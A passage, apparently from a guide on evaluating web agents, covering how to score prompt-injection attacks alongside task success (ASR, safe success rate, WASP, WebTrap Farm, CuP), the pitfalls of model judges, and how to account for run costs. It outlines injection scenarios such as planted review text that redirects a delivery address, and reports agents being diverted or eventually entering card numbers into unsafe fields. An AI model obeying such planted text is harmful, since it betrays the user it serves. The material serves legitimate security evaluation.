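Comparisons on WebArena also depend on what its tasks are like. Piet and colleagues went through them and asked whether somebody with a complete and reliable API could write a program for each task in advance, using only the user's request. They sorted the tasks into three groups:

| What the task requires | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program, with no language model while it runs | Add the best-rated headphones under $200 to the basket | 81% |
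| A fixed program that calls a model to interpret text | Delete negative reviews | 19% |
| Steps that the agent learns only from the content it reads | Read my emails and do everything they ask | 0% |

Piet and colleagues ran no agent, and they assumed complete APIs, which the forum plainly lacks. One person labelled each site's tasks before all six annotators reviewed the labels together, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently. Piet and colleagues were also arguing that web agents should plan this way by default, and several of them later built Baya. Labels from a second team would be useful, especially for tasks on the border between the first two groups. The zero is easier to trust because the tasks are public and a single counterexample would refute it.

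Baya's programs called a model much less often than the 19% figure would suggest. On the four sites where Baya ran, Piet and colleagues' labels imply that about 16% of tasks need a model while the program is running, but Baya's programs called one in only 1.8% of cases. This may be partly because the model can use background knowledge while writing the program, such as the fact that the Liberty Bell is in Philadelphia. Baya's programs also often used approximate text matching, which is cheaper than calling a model and gives an attacker no model to influence. But text matching can miss a relevant sentence that uses different words. A program that searches headphone reviews for the word "small" will overlook a customer who says the ear cups pinch. To find out whether Baya took such shortcuts, a tester would have to look at its failures on the tasks in the second group.

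No WebArena task has the agent follow steps given on a web page, so the benchmark already favours agents that plan in advance. The audits have probably strengthened this bias, because the auditors rewrote or dropped tasks with vague instructions, which are hard to grade. Reactive agents have an advantage on vague requests. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". An agent that has committed to a program in advance may search for the misspelt word, find nothing and stop, while a reactive agent can see the empty results page and try again with the correct spelling.

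A tester could add a few dozen requests with misspellings or missing details, and some that require the agent to follow steps written on a page. The answer and state checks work for these too, as long as she decides in advance which outcomes would satisfy the user. She should report the results separately from the WebArena score, because averaging them together would hide which kind of request each agent handles badly.

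## Scoring attacks and task success in the same run

An attacked run needs two evaluators. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, just as it would on a clean site, and the other checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a kettle's reviews, and one review contains an instruction to change her delivery address. The agent could write a good summary, change the address, do both or do neither, so one result can't be inferred from the other.

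### The four outcomes

With two yes-or-no verdicts, an attacked run can end in four ways:

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | She gets her summary and keeps her address | She gets her summary, but her next parcel goes to the attacker |
| **Task not done** | She gets no summary and keeps her address | She gets no summary, and her next parcel goes to the attacker |

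A successful attack is hardest for a user to notice when the task also succeeds (top right), because the agent has done what she asked. When both fail (bottom left), the agent may have recognised the attack and stopped, or it may have crashed or gone to the wrong page.

Three rates follow from the table, each a share of all attacked runs:

- Task success under attack = (task done, attack failed + task done, attack succeeded) ÷ all attacked runs
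- Attack success rate (ASR) = (task done, attack succeeded + task not done, attack succeeded) ÷ all attacked runs
- Safe success rate = (task done, attack failed) ÷ all attacked runs

Here are three imagined agents with the same ASR, each tested in 100 attacked runs:

| | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, attack failed | 65 | 10 | 50 |
| Task done, attack succeeded | 5 | 5 | 20 |
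| Task not done, attack succeeded | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Task not done, attack failed | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| **Attack success rate** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Task success under attack** | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| **Safe success rate** | 65% | 10% | 50% |

P, Q and R would score the same on a security test alone, though Q hardly ever finishes a task. Adding task success under attack reveals Q's weakness but leaves P and R tied. Only the safe success rate distinguishes P from R. Every successful attack on R occurred in a run where R also finished the task, so R's users would have the least warning.

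Most papers publish task success and ASR but not the safe success rate. Readers can still calculate its limits from the other two. The safe success rate is at least task success minus ASR (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of task success and 100% minus ASR. For P and R, it is between 50% and 70%.

The range of possible safe success rates matters most when attacks still succeed often. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) describes a defence that trains a model to pay less attention to untrusted text. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that call tools, the undefended model completed 53.64% of tasks under attack and had an ASR of 23.78%, so its safe success rate could be anywhere from 29.9% to 53.6%. On WASP, a larger model with the defence completed 81.4% and had an ASR of 1.4%, so the range was only 80.0% to 81.4%.

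Testers also have to decide how to score a run that doesn't finish normally. Shilov and colleagues stopped any AgentDojo run that exceeded a length limit and scored both the user's task and the attack as failed. This rule is simple, but an agent may have carried out the attack before reaching the limit. It's safer to check the final state of the site or accounts however the run ended.

### AgentDojo's three measures

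AgentDojo reports three figures:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | User tasks completed with no attack present | 97 user tasks |
| Utility under attack | User tasks completed with an attack present | 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal |
| Attack success rate | Attacker goals completed | The same 949 pairs |

For all three figures, fixed code checks the final state of the simulated accounts. On these definitions, a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's counts toward both of the last two figures. *WebTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks that divert browser agents in the middle of a task, explicitly counts the user's task as done whether or not the attacker hijacked the agent. Testers who exclude hijacked runs should call their figure the safe success rate.

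The clean test shows whether an agent can complete its tasks without an attack. Shilov and colleagues adapted an earlier defence, ASIDE, to a small open model and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% on AgentDojo. But the defended model had largely lost the ability to call tools, so it completed only 9.47% of the clean tasks, compared with 66.32% for the undefended model.

Some tests measure whether attacks succeed but not whether the user's task was done. LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an email assistant, is one of these, so Shilov and colleagues added a measure of task success by having Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each summary covered all the relevant emails. ASIDE again had an ASR of 0.00%, but it produced acceptable summaries only 0.96% of the time. One version of their own defence had an ASR of 0.05% and produced acceptable summaries 98.97% of the time.

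On AgentDojo, utility minus utility under attack is a slightly inaccurate measure of the damage attacks do, because the two averages weight tasks differently. The clean test counts each user task once, while the attacked test counts it once per attacker goal. Email, calendar and file tasks make up 40 of the 97 user tasks (41%) but 560 of the 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal (59%), so an agent that is unusually good at them could appear to improve under attack. Giving each clean result the weight its task has in the attacked test corrects this.

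Attacks can also cause a real increase in task success. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested agents that use tools supplied by web pages, and found that a malicious tool whose name suited the task could guide an agent through more of the work than it would otherwise have done. The paper therefore requires task success to be compared only with a baseline that has no attacks. That is the right comparison for measuring how much a defence reduces task success in normal use. Testers still need to measure task success under attack to see whether an attacker can disable the agent, as hostile adverts did in DoomArena when a guard model stopped every task.

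### How far an attack has to get

The attacks in WASP, a set of 84 cases on GitLab and forum sites, usually take several steps, so an agent can start on one and never finish. Evtimov and colleagues measure both outcomes. Intermediate ASR is the share of runs in which the agent was diverted towards the attacker's goal at some point, as judged by GPT-4o from the agent's reasoning and actions. End-to-end ASR is the share in which the agent reached that goal. A fixed rule determines this from the final state, for example by checking whether the attacker now owns the project.

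The 2025 results are now history, but they still show how differently the two rates can behave:

| Agent tested in 2025 | Intermediate ASR | End-to-end ASR | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning about planted instructions | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank the user's instructions above a page's | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| o1, trained in the same way | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
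| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no added defence | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both had an end-to-end attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of its runs, and it finished less than a third of its tasks. It did no harm because it was also bad at the attacker's tasks, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Across all the agents, attacks diverted up to 86% of runs but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

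In one run, the user asked GPT-4o to comment on an issue, and the planted text contained an instruction to make her profile public. The agent opened the profile settings, then stopped following that instruction and went back to look for the issue. It no longer had the issue's address, so it completed neither task. This run counts as a success for the attacker under intermediate ASR but not under end-to-end ASR.

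Agents also returned to the user's task after an attack diverted them. Attacks diverted o1 in 72 of the 84 runs, and o1 completed the user's task in 59, so both happened in at least 47.

End-to-end ASR and intermediate ASR are both worth publishing. End-to-end ASR measures the harm an agent does now, while intermediate ASR gives some warning of the harm it might do with a better model, since a more capable agent is more likely to complete an attack once it starts. Combining intermediate ASR with success on the user's task also gives a stricter safe success rate, which excludes every run where the agent began following the attacker's instructions.

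WASP also uses fixed rules to judge task success under attack, for example by checking that an issue has gained a thumbs-up. Its clean score comes from a separate set of 37 tasks, according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to ignore injected instructions. With the defence by Shilov and colleagues, the larger model completed 62.2% of the clean tasks and 81.4% of the attacked ones, probably because the attacked tasks are easier. *WebTrap* avoids this mismatch by running each user task in a clean environment before attacking it.

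A 2026 rerun of WASP shows what a joint table can look like. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, compared a basic agent with Prudentia, which hides untrusted text from the model that plans and blocks consequential actions once that model has seen any. They counted a diverted run as a successful attack even if the agent never reached the attacker's goal. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

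| Site | Basic agent: ASR | Basic agent: tasks done | Prudentia: ASR | Prudentia: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.6% | 72.9% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Forum | 61.1% | 25.0% | 0% | 58.3% |

Kolluri and colleagues say Prudentia did better on the forum because the planted text confused the basic agent but never reached Prudentia's planner. This is plausible, especially since the gain appeared where attacks succeeded most often. But the table includes no runs without attacks, so it can't show whether Prudentia loses anything in those conditions, and WASP's tasks are probably too easy to reveal such a loss anyway.

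Kolluri and colleagues also recorded how often each agent would have needed a person's approval. An agent that stops ten times to ask permission has finished the task with a lot of help. They define a family of completion rates, TCR@k, as the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals. They point out that earlier studies allowed defended agents no approvals and compared them with undefended agents that effectively had unlimited ones, which exaggerated how much the defences reduced task completion. A fair comparison allows every agent the same number of approvals. With none allowed, the basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's clean tasks and Prudentia completed 59.1%, again with o3-mini.

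Other researchers define a successful attack differently. *Prismata* (2026), which describes a defence that removes or restricts untrusted parts of a page, counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent interacts with the malicious content, for example by clicking a link. This definition is reasonable for malicious links, because one click can be enough to compromise a browser, but it would be too strict for a review that merely contains a link to the attacker's shop. If an ASR is published without its definition, readers can't tell whether the attacks only affected the agent's reasoning, made it click the wrong thing or led to a stolen account.

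An attack may also fail because the agent never encounters it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts runs with hostile pop-ups into four stages: the agent did not reach the pop-up, reached it without interacting, interacted without completing the attack, or completed it. One of the two kinds of agent in the benchmark, with no defence, completed the attack in 93.3% of runs and never reached the pop-up in the other 6.7%, so its failed attacks are not evidence of resistance. The other kind reached the pop-up in every run and did not interact with it in 15.3% of them, which is better evidence of resistance.

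### Separating defence from inability

An agent that reaches an attack may still fail to carry it out for lack of skill, so Wu and colleagues gave each attack in WebTrap Farm a harmless version. If the attack tries to make the agent download a malicious file, the harmless task is to download the file with the malicious content removed. If a user requests a biased forum post, the harmless task is to write a positive post on the same forum.

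A case is an attack success if the agent performs the unsafe action, a defence success if it doesn't but completes the twin, and a capability failure if it does neither.

Wu and colleagues then calculate three rates:

- ASR = attack successes ÷ (attack successes + defence successes)
- Defence success rate = defence successes ÷ (attack successes + defence successes)
- Task completion rate = (attack successes + defence successes) ÷ all attack cases

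The first two always add up to 100%. The third has a misleading name, because it measures whether the agent could perform the interaction the attacker wanted, not whether it finished the user's task. WebTrap Farm therefore covers only the attack half of the four-outcome table, and a joint evaluation still needs a separate check of the user's task. In *Prismata*, "defence success" instead means that the defence removed or restricted the hostile content, whatever the agent did next.

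If a tester requests the attacker's goal directly, as AgentDojo does, a cautious model might refuse to send someone's bank details to a stranger, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it couldn't do it. A harmless twin makes this mistake less likely. The model might still refuse a twin that looks risky, such as one that involves granting camera access, so failed twins are worth reading.

The 505 attack cases are 160 harmful user requests, 158 prompt injections and 187 deceptive pages. Wu and colleagues ran them on six harnesses with seven models each, or 42 combinations, and recorded the results from within the pages. The overall ASR was 32.55%. For prompt injection alone it was 33.54%, which is the better figure to compare with other injection tests.

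The overall average hides large differences between kinds of attack. Agent-E had the lowest overall ASR of the six harnesses, at 20.24%. But Skyvern 1.0 was far better against prompt injection, with an ASR of 8.04% compared with Agent-E's 25.16%. Its overall ASR was higher than Agent-E's because it obeyed 32.75% of the harmful user requests. A company whose own employees will use the agent may care little about those requests, in which case the injection ASR is the more useful figure for choosing a harness.

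### What leaving out capability failures does

Skyvern 2.0 and Agent-E show how much the denominator matters. The first three rows below come from Wu and colleagues, and the rest follow by multiplication:

| | Skyvern 2.0 | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|
| Could perform the interaction | 85.25% | 61.33% |
| Attack succeeded, as a share of those cases | 41.99% | 20.24% |
| Defence succeeded, as a share of those cases | 58.01% | 79.76% |
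| Attack succeeded, as a share of all cases | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Defence succeeded, as a share of all cases | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Capability failure, as a share of all cases | 14.8% | 38.7% |

Across all cases, attacks succeeded about a third as often against Agent-E as against Skyvern 2.0. Excluding capability failures, they succeeded about half as often. Agent-E still looks safer, but some of its lead came from being less capable. The two harnesses demonstrated a defence in almost exactly the same share of all cases, but Skyvern 2.0 obeyed the attacker in many of the cases where Agent-E could not do the interaction, or at least in a similar number of cases.

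We don't know what Agent-E would have done in the 38.7% of cases it couldn't handle. If a better model let it handle them and every one of those attacks succeeded, its ASR would be 51.1%. Skyvern 2.0's would be 50.5% on the same assumption. This assumption is very pessimistic for Agent-E, which resisted four in five of the attacks within its abilities, but it means the two agents' ranking by ASR might not hold.

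Wu and colleagues ran a similar check. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how much the harness, the language model and the combination of the two affected security, then repeated the analysis with the capability failures relabelled in extreme ways. All three effects remained highly significant. This is good evidence for their main claim, that the harness matters, but it does not show that any particular pair of harnesses would stay in the same order after relabelling.

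Dropping the failures also means that each agent is scored on a different set of cases. Wu and colleagues found that the harness and model strongly affected which cases could be scored. If Agent-E's capability failures were mostly on complicated pages, its 79.76% comes from the simpler ones, where attacks may be easier or harder to resist. A tester comparing two agents should also compare them on just the cases both could handle, and publish the counts for all three labels so that readers can choose their own denominator.

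Excluding invalid runs can remove nearly all of a test's cases. Shilov and colleagues reran InjecAgent, an older test for agents that call tools, on a model trained with the SecAlign defence. In one setting with 100 cases, one attack succeeded, four failed, and the other 95 runs ended in output that the test's software could not use. The ASR is 1% if all cases count and 20% if only the valid ones do. Neither figure is much use, because the 1% counts broken output as a successful defence and the 20% rests on five cases. When Shilov and colleagues let the model call tools in its native format, the ASR was 5%.

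A twin is only a rough test of whether an agent can do the task. Wu and colleagues set the models to their least random setting and required one completed run per case, but an agent that succeeds at a download seven times in ten will sometimes fail the twin by chance. The tester then discards a case in which the agent did resist the attack. Running each twin three times would help, and twins are easy to repeat because they need no attack text.

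### Unsafe actions with nothing planted

WebTrap Farm also includes control cases in which nobody planted an instruction or a deceptive message, but the agent can still do something unsafe, such as fill in a credit card field in a form for choosing courses. Unsafe actions were sometimes more common in these cases than in the attacks. In the prompt injection tests, the SeeAct harness performed the unsafe action in 50.00% of the control cases and 49.37% of the cases with injected text. In the deceptive page tests, the text-based version of Browser Use did so in 41.27% of the control cases and 36.30% of the cases with a deceptive message.

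Wu and colleagues conclude from the agents' logs that obvious attack phrases sometimes make the model cautious, while an innocent-looking field does not. The agent fills it in because it was asked to fill in forms. They regard this as a weakness of the harness, which doesn't check whether an action is needed for the user's goal.

These results make an ASR harder to interpret. If half of the runs end with a card number in the form regardless of what the page says, the injected text can't have caused most of those entries. A tester should report the control rate next to the ASR and describe only the difference as the effect of the attack. How much the control failures matter also depends on who the attacker is. A reviewer can't add a credit card field to somebody else's shop, so these failures matter most on sites whose owner the user has no reason to trust.

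The length of a run can also affect the result. Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It recognised the field as risky and left it blank. After submitting the form, it failed to notice that the application had gone through, and started again. Over repeated attempts, it went from rejecting the field as unsafe to dismissing it as irrelevant, and finally entered the number. A tester who scored only the agent's first response would have recorded that it resisted the attack. Testers should judge the whole run and give every agent the same step limit, because an agent with more steps has more chances to comply with the attack.

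### Completion under policy

Another way to combine success and safety is to give credit for a task only if the agent broke no rules while doing it. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this completion under policy, or CuP:

CuP = tasks completed with no policy violations ÷ all tasks

The benchmark has 375 tasks on GitLab, WebArena's shop administration site and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The tasks have 3,057 policies, about eight each. A policy might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer's record, stay out of the financial reports, or avoid inventing a missing email address. Some policies concern hostile text, such as an instruction hidden in a "Job Title" field, but most would apply even without an attacker.

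Three open agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, and 15.0% without breaking a policy (CuP), so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with a single policy and 7.1% on those with five or more. More policies mean more ways to fail, but tasks with many policies may also be harder to complete. Separating these two effects would require each group's completion rate regardless of violations.

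CuP is like the safe success rate, except that it requires the agent to break no policy instead of requiring the attack to fail. It is a good headline figure because an agent can't score well by refusing everything or by obeying everything. But it gives no credit for failing safely, so an agent that stops and asks for help scores zero on that task, just like one that fails the task and deletes the customer database. An agent can also raise its CuP by completing more of the easy tasks while its violations on other tasks get worse.

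For this reason, Levy and colleagues also report the ordinary completion rate and a risk ratio for each of six kinds of policy, which is the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that kind. A tester who uses CuP for prompt injection should likewise publish the ASR. Levy and colleagues also define a stricter measure for repeated runs, all-pass@k, which counts a task only if the agent completes it in all k runs. The same rule would suit safe success, since a user who reorders ink every month needs the agent to be safe each time.

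### When a model is the judge

Testers can use fixed rules to check whether an address changed or a project disappeared, but they use language models to judge whether an agent's reasoning went wrong or a forum post is biased, because rules can't easily capture these. The models can be very accurate when the question is clear. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the harmful user requests and had two people check 672 of its 6,720 verdicts. The two people agreed with each other 99.26% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their agreed verdict 99.55% of the time, or about three errors.

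We can't assume the same accuracy for WASP's intermediate ASR, which is harder to judge. An agent may quote the planted instruction to reject it, or act oddly because the agent is confused. Evtimov and colleagues included such examples in the judge's instructions. The judge also needs access to the agent's reasoning, which makers of commercial agents may not provide.

Even rare judging errors matter when attacks seldom succeed. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and a judge catches 99% of the successful attacks but wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. The measured ASR will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged runs will be false positives. An agent with a true ASR of zero would have a measured ASR of 2%.

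The problem gets worse if the judge examines each step separately. *WebTrap* follows WASP's step-by-step method and counts a run as diverted if the judge flags any step in it. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 20 steps has an 18% chance of being flagged, compared with 5% for a run of five steps. Agents that take more steps would therefore look less secure, even if no attack had diverted them.

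Testers can limit these errors by checking the final state with rules wherever possible and using the model judge only to decide whether the agent was diverted. When few runs are flagged, a person can read all of them. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, with the agents' names removed, because any attacks the judge missed will be among the unflagged runs.

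## Measuring what a run costs

An agent can complete its tasks and resist attacks but still be too expensive to use. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) started the demand for cost reporting by arguing that evaluations have to control for cost, because otherwise developers can raise scores slightly by making more and more calls to a model. The paper reported average accuracy alongside average total cost for coding agents, each run five times on 164 programming problems.

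### What to count

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Tokens and money are only two of the quantities worth recording:

| Quantity | What to record | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Fresh input, cached input and output, separately | When prices change and readers want to recalculate |
| Money | The bill for every model call in the run | When a buyer decides whether the agent is worth using |
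| Elapsed time | Seconds from the request to the final answer | When the user is waiting |
| Steps | The number of actions, and whether the run hit the limit | When runs get stuck in loops |
| Helper models | The calls, tokens and price of each | When a second model trims pages or checks actions |
| Human approvals | How often the agent stopped to ask | When the user wants to leave it alone |
| Preparation | Hours and money spent on each site | When few people will use the agent on that site |

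Steps are a poor substitute for tokens because later steps usually cost more than earlier ones. If the harness keeps old pages in its history, the model reads them again at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over a run:

Total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Here N is the number of model calls, P is the size of the first input, and T is the average number of tokens that each step adds. If P is 2,000 tokens and T is 5,000, a run of 10 steps uses 245,000 input tokens and a run of 20 steps uses 990,000, roughly four times as many.

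A harness can avoid most of this growth by discarding old content, but the agent may need it later. Zhang and colleagues tested tool-calling agents, using models from two providers, on 12 tasks that depend on earlier results. The agents completed two tasks with each provider when those results were deleted, compared with 10 for one provider and 11 for the other when the results were compressed.

The cost of helper models is easy to leave out. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) reports it separately. On 330 office tasks, an agent that read unfiltered pages cost $55.60. When a helper model selected the relevant passages first, the main model cost $34.80 and the helper $1.40, but task success fell from 53.6% to 46.4%. Selecting passages by keyword needed no helper model, cost $34.30 and kept success at 53.3%. Helper models aren't always this cheap. *AttriGuard* (2026),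 which presents a defence for agents that call tools, counts only the tokens used by the agent doing the user's task. Several of the defences it compares also call other models, but those calls are reflected only in the elapsed time.

Human approvals don't appear on any provider's bill, but they interrupt the user. An agent that runs thirty errands a day and asks for two approvals on each will interrupt its user sixty times a day.

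### Why tokens and money can disagree

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and charges less to process again. Output usually costs several times as much as fresh input. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. These prices are invented, as are the two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
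| Fresh input | 80,000 tokens, $0.24 | 350,000 tokens, $1.05 |
| Cached input | 900,000 tokens, $0.27 | None |
| Output | 20,000 tokens, $0.30 | 50,000 tokens, $0.75 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000 tokens, $0.81** | **400,000 tokens, $1.80** |

Agent A uses two and a half times as many tokens as B but costs less than half as much. With caching off, A would cost $3.24, more than B. A published cost therefore means little unless readers know whether caching was on.

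Token count and cost also rank agents differently in real tests. Chow and colleagues report that an earlier version of Baya, the agent that writes its program in advance, used less than a third as many tokens as the reactive agent with API access but cost about twice as much.

Output includes any reasoning the model writes before it answers, even if the user never sees it. Most providers let developers choose how much reasoning a model does, and a higher setting can increase both cost and response time.

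### Failed runs and the step limit

Suppose an agent runs an errand ten times. Eight runs cost $0.10 each, and two get stuck, continue to the step limit and cost $1.00 each. The median cost is $0.10 and the mean is $0.28. Testers should report both, because the median describes a typical run and the mean is needed to estimate total spending. A company that runs the errand a thousand times will pay about $280, not the $100 it would expect from the median.

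In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones with one small model and 2.5 times as many with another. The agents often repeated the same actions without making progress. A tester who averages the cost of only the successful runs will therefore underestimate the bill, especially if the agent fails often.

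The step limit determines how expensive a failure can get. Nikolić and colleagues allowed their agent 120 steps and counted longer runs as failures, while Chow and colleagues stopped their reactive agents at 30. If a harness kept every page, the total history it sent to the model over 120 steps would be about 16 times as large as over 30. A low limit reduces the cost of failures but also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

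Two averages are useful. Cost per attempted task is the total bill divided by the number of tasks tried, and cost per completed task is the same bill divided by the number completed. An agent that refuses everything would cost almost nothing per attempt, but it would have no cost per completed task because it never completes one.

Wei and colleagues' results on WebArena Verified show how the two averages work. The last column comes from dividing their cost per task by the success rate:

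| Model | Tasks completed | Average steps | Cost per attempted task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.6% | 8.1 | $0.001 | $0.003 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | 13.8 | $0.053 | $0.096 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | 9.9 | $0.335 | $0.557 |

GPT-5.2 took fewer steps than GPT-5 mini but cost six times as much per attempt. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 would cost $28.20 more and complete about five more tasks, or roughly $5.50 per extra task. The averages don't show this figure, so it's worth calculating whenever one agent is slightly better but much more expensive. Newer models have overtaken these models, but the same calculation applies.

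### Keeping the accounts

A reader can compare two agents' costs only if the testers counted the same things. A few rules cover most of the problems:

- Count every run, including failures. If the harness retries a task, count all the attempts.
- Give the source and date of the prices, and say whether caching was on.
- Report fresh input, cached input and output separately.
- State the step limit, any time limit, and the reasoning effort for each model.
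- Include every model the agent called, even one that the harness chose by itself.
- Give the mean and median cost per attempted task, and the cost per completed task.

Chow and colleagues' cost accounting for Baya is a good example. It includes every model call used to write, test and run the program, and to rewrite it after a failure. The team took token counts from the models' logs and prices from either LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers, or OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. They describe the results as estimates, not invoiced charges. They also report stopping each attempt to write a program after 900 seconds, and using high reasoning effort with Claude and medium effort with the other models.

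Their cost table gives only averages and a single total for tokens, so readers can't use it alone to recalculate the costs at new prices or tell whether a few long runs account for much of the bill. As Chow and colleagues acknowledge, the reported costs also exclude the manual work of building an interface for each website. Excluding that work is reasonable for a cost per run, but a buyer still has to pay for it.

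### Spreading the cost of preparation

To include one-off work, the tester can divide it among the tasks it will serve:

Full cost per task = cost of the run + (building + upkeep) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose one agent costs $0.20 per run but needs an interface that costs $2,000 to build and $1,000 to maintain in its first year. A second agent costs $0.50 per run and needs no preparation.

| Tasks in the first year | Agent with preparation | Agent without |
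|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.20 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | $0.23 | $0.50 |

This $3,000 should be divided by the number of tasks expected from everyone who shares the interface, not by the number in the benchmark. Dividing it among the 171 shop tasks in Chow and colleagues' test would add $17.54 to each, which would not measure the cost in real use. A tester who doesn't know how many tasks to expect can publish the hours of work and let readers do the division.

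Preparation can't save money if the prepared agent also costs more to run, as Baya did compared with the reactive agents. Its buyers would be paying for better security and more completed tasks. Baya could save money if it reused its programs, as Chow and colleagues suggest. Most of the programs called no model while they ran, so running one again would cost almost nothing. At the reported average costs, a program would become cheaper than the browser-only reactive agent on its fifth use. Reuse might suit a user who reorders the same ink every month, but the team didn't test it, and a program may stop working when the site changes.

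### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier *AI Agents That Matter*, presents a public leaderboard that records cost beside accuracy. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, science, customer service and web tasks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The leaderboard's software logs every model call, counts the tokens for each task, and converts them to dollars at the prices of 24 September 2025.

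For each benchmark, they plot accuracy against cost and mark the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues also draw the frontier with tokens in place of dollars, because prices can change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the dollar frontier in only one.

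The web results come from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Running the whole set cost $171 with the SeeAct harness and GPT-5, and $1,577 with the Browser Use harness and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the harness and the model changed, the comparison can't separate their effects, although Kapoor and colleagues present the difference as an effect of the harness. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

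The leaderboard doesn't rank agents by speed, because Kapoor and colleagues ran many tasks at once and providers' request limits may have slowed some of them. None of the nine benchmarks measures prompt injection. This omission matters when a developer splits tasks between two agents, an idea the leaderboard takes from *AI Agents That Matter*. Sending, say, 30% of tasks to one and 70% to the other averages their accuracy and cost, and changing the split can reach any point between the two. The attack success rate averages out too, but an attacker who leaves text on a popular page will reach both agents, and may need only one success against the weaker one.

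Testing itself is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) estimates from the leaderboard's data that evaluating one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. The median for Online Mind2Web alone was $276 per agent, or $0.92 per task, and the cost per task ranged from $0.02 to $5.37. At $0.92 per run, testing four agents once on WebArena's 812 tasks and three times on WASP's 84 attacks would cost about $3,900.

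Ndzomga suggests saving money by running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the agents' ranking, but it predicted their scores much less accurately. A joint evaluation needs those scores because a buyer wants to know how many tasks an agent will complete, not just which agent completes more. The method also doesn't identify which attacks a tester could safely drop.

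### Pages, search indexes and site functions

An agent's way of reading websites can affect its cost as much as its choice of model. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated electronics shops and gave agents the same 91 tasks through four interfaces:

- With HTML, the agent clicks through the shops' ordinary pages.
- With RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), it searches an index of pages collected from all four shops, and calls functions to buy things.
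- With MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools), it calls functions that each shop defines in its own way.
- With NLWeb, it asks each shop questions in ordinary language and gets answers in a common format.

They tested each interface with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged the results:

| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
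|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| RAG | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

The HTML agents completed the fewest tasks and cost the most. They needed about 23 steps per task, because even a simple search meant finding the search box, filling it in and reading the results page. RAG and NLWeb cost the same to the nearest cent, although NLWeb used 50% more tokens than RAG.

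These averages combine models with very different results. When searching for a specific product, the HTML agent took 92 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 624 seconds with GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. The HTML agent with GPT-4.1 was the only combination to complete every task that involved filling a basket or checking out.

None of the agents used prompt caching, which might have narrowed the gap in cost. The figures also leave out the cost of building the index, which Steiner and colleagues consider negligible, and the work a shop would need to do to offer MCP or NLWeb. HTML is the only one of the four that an agent can use on an ordinary shop today without someone else preparing it first.

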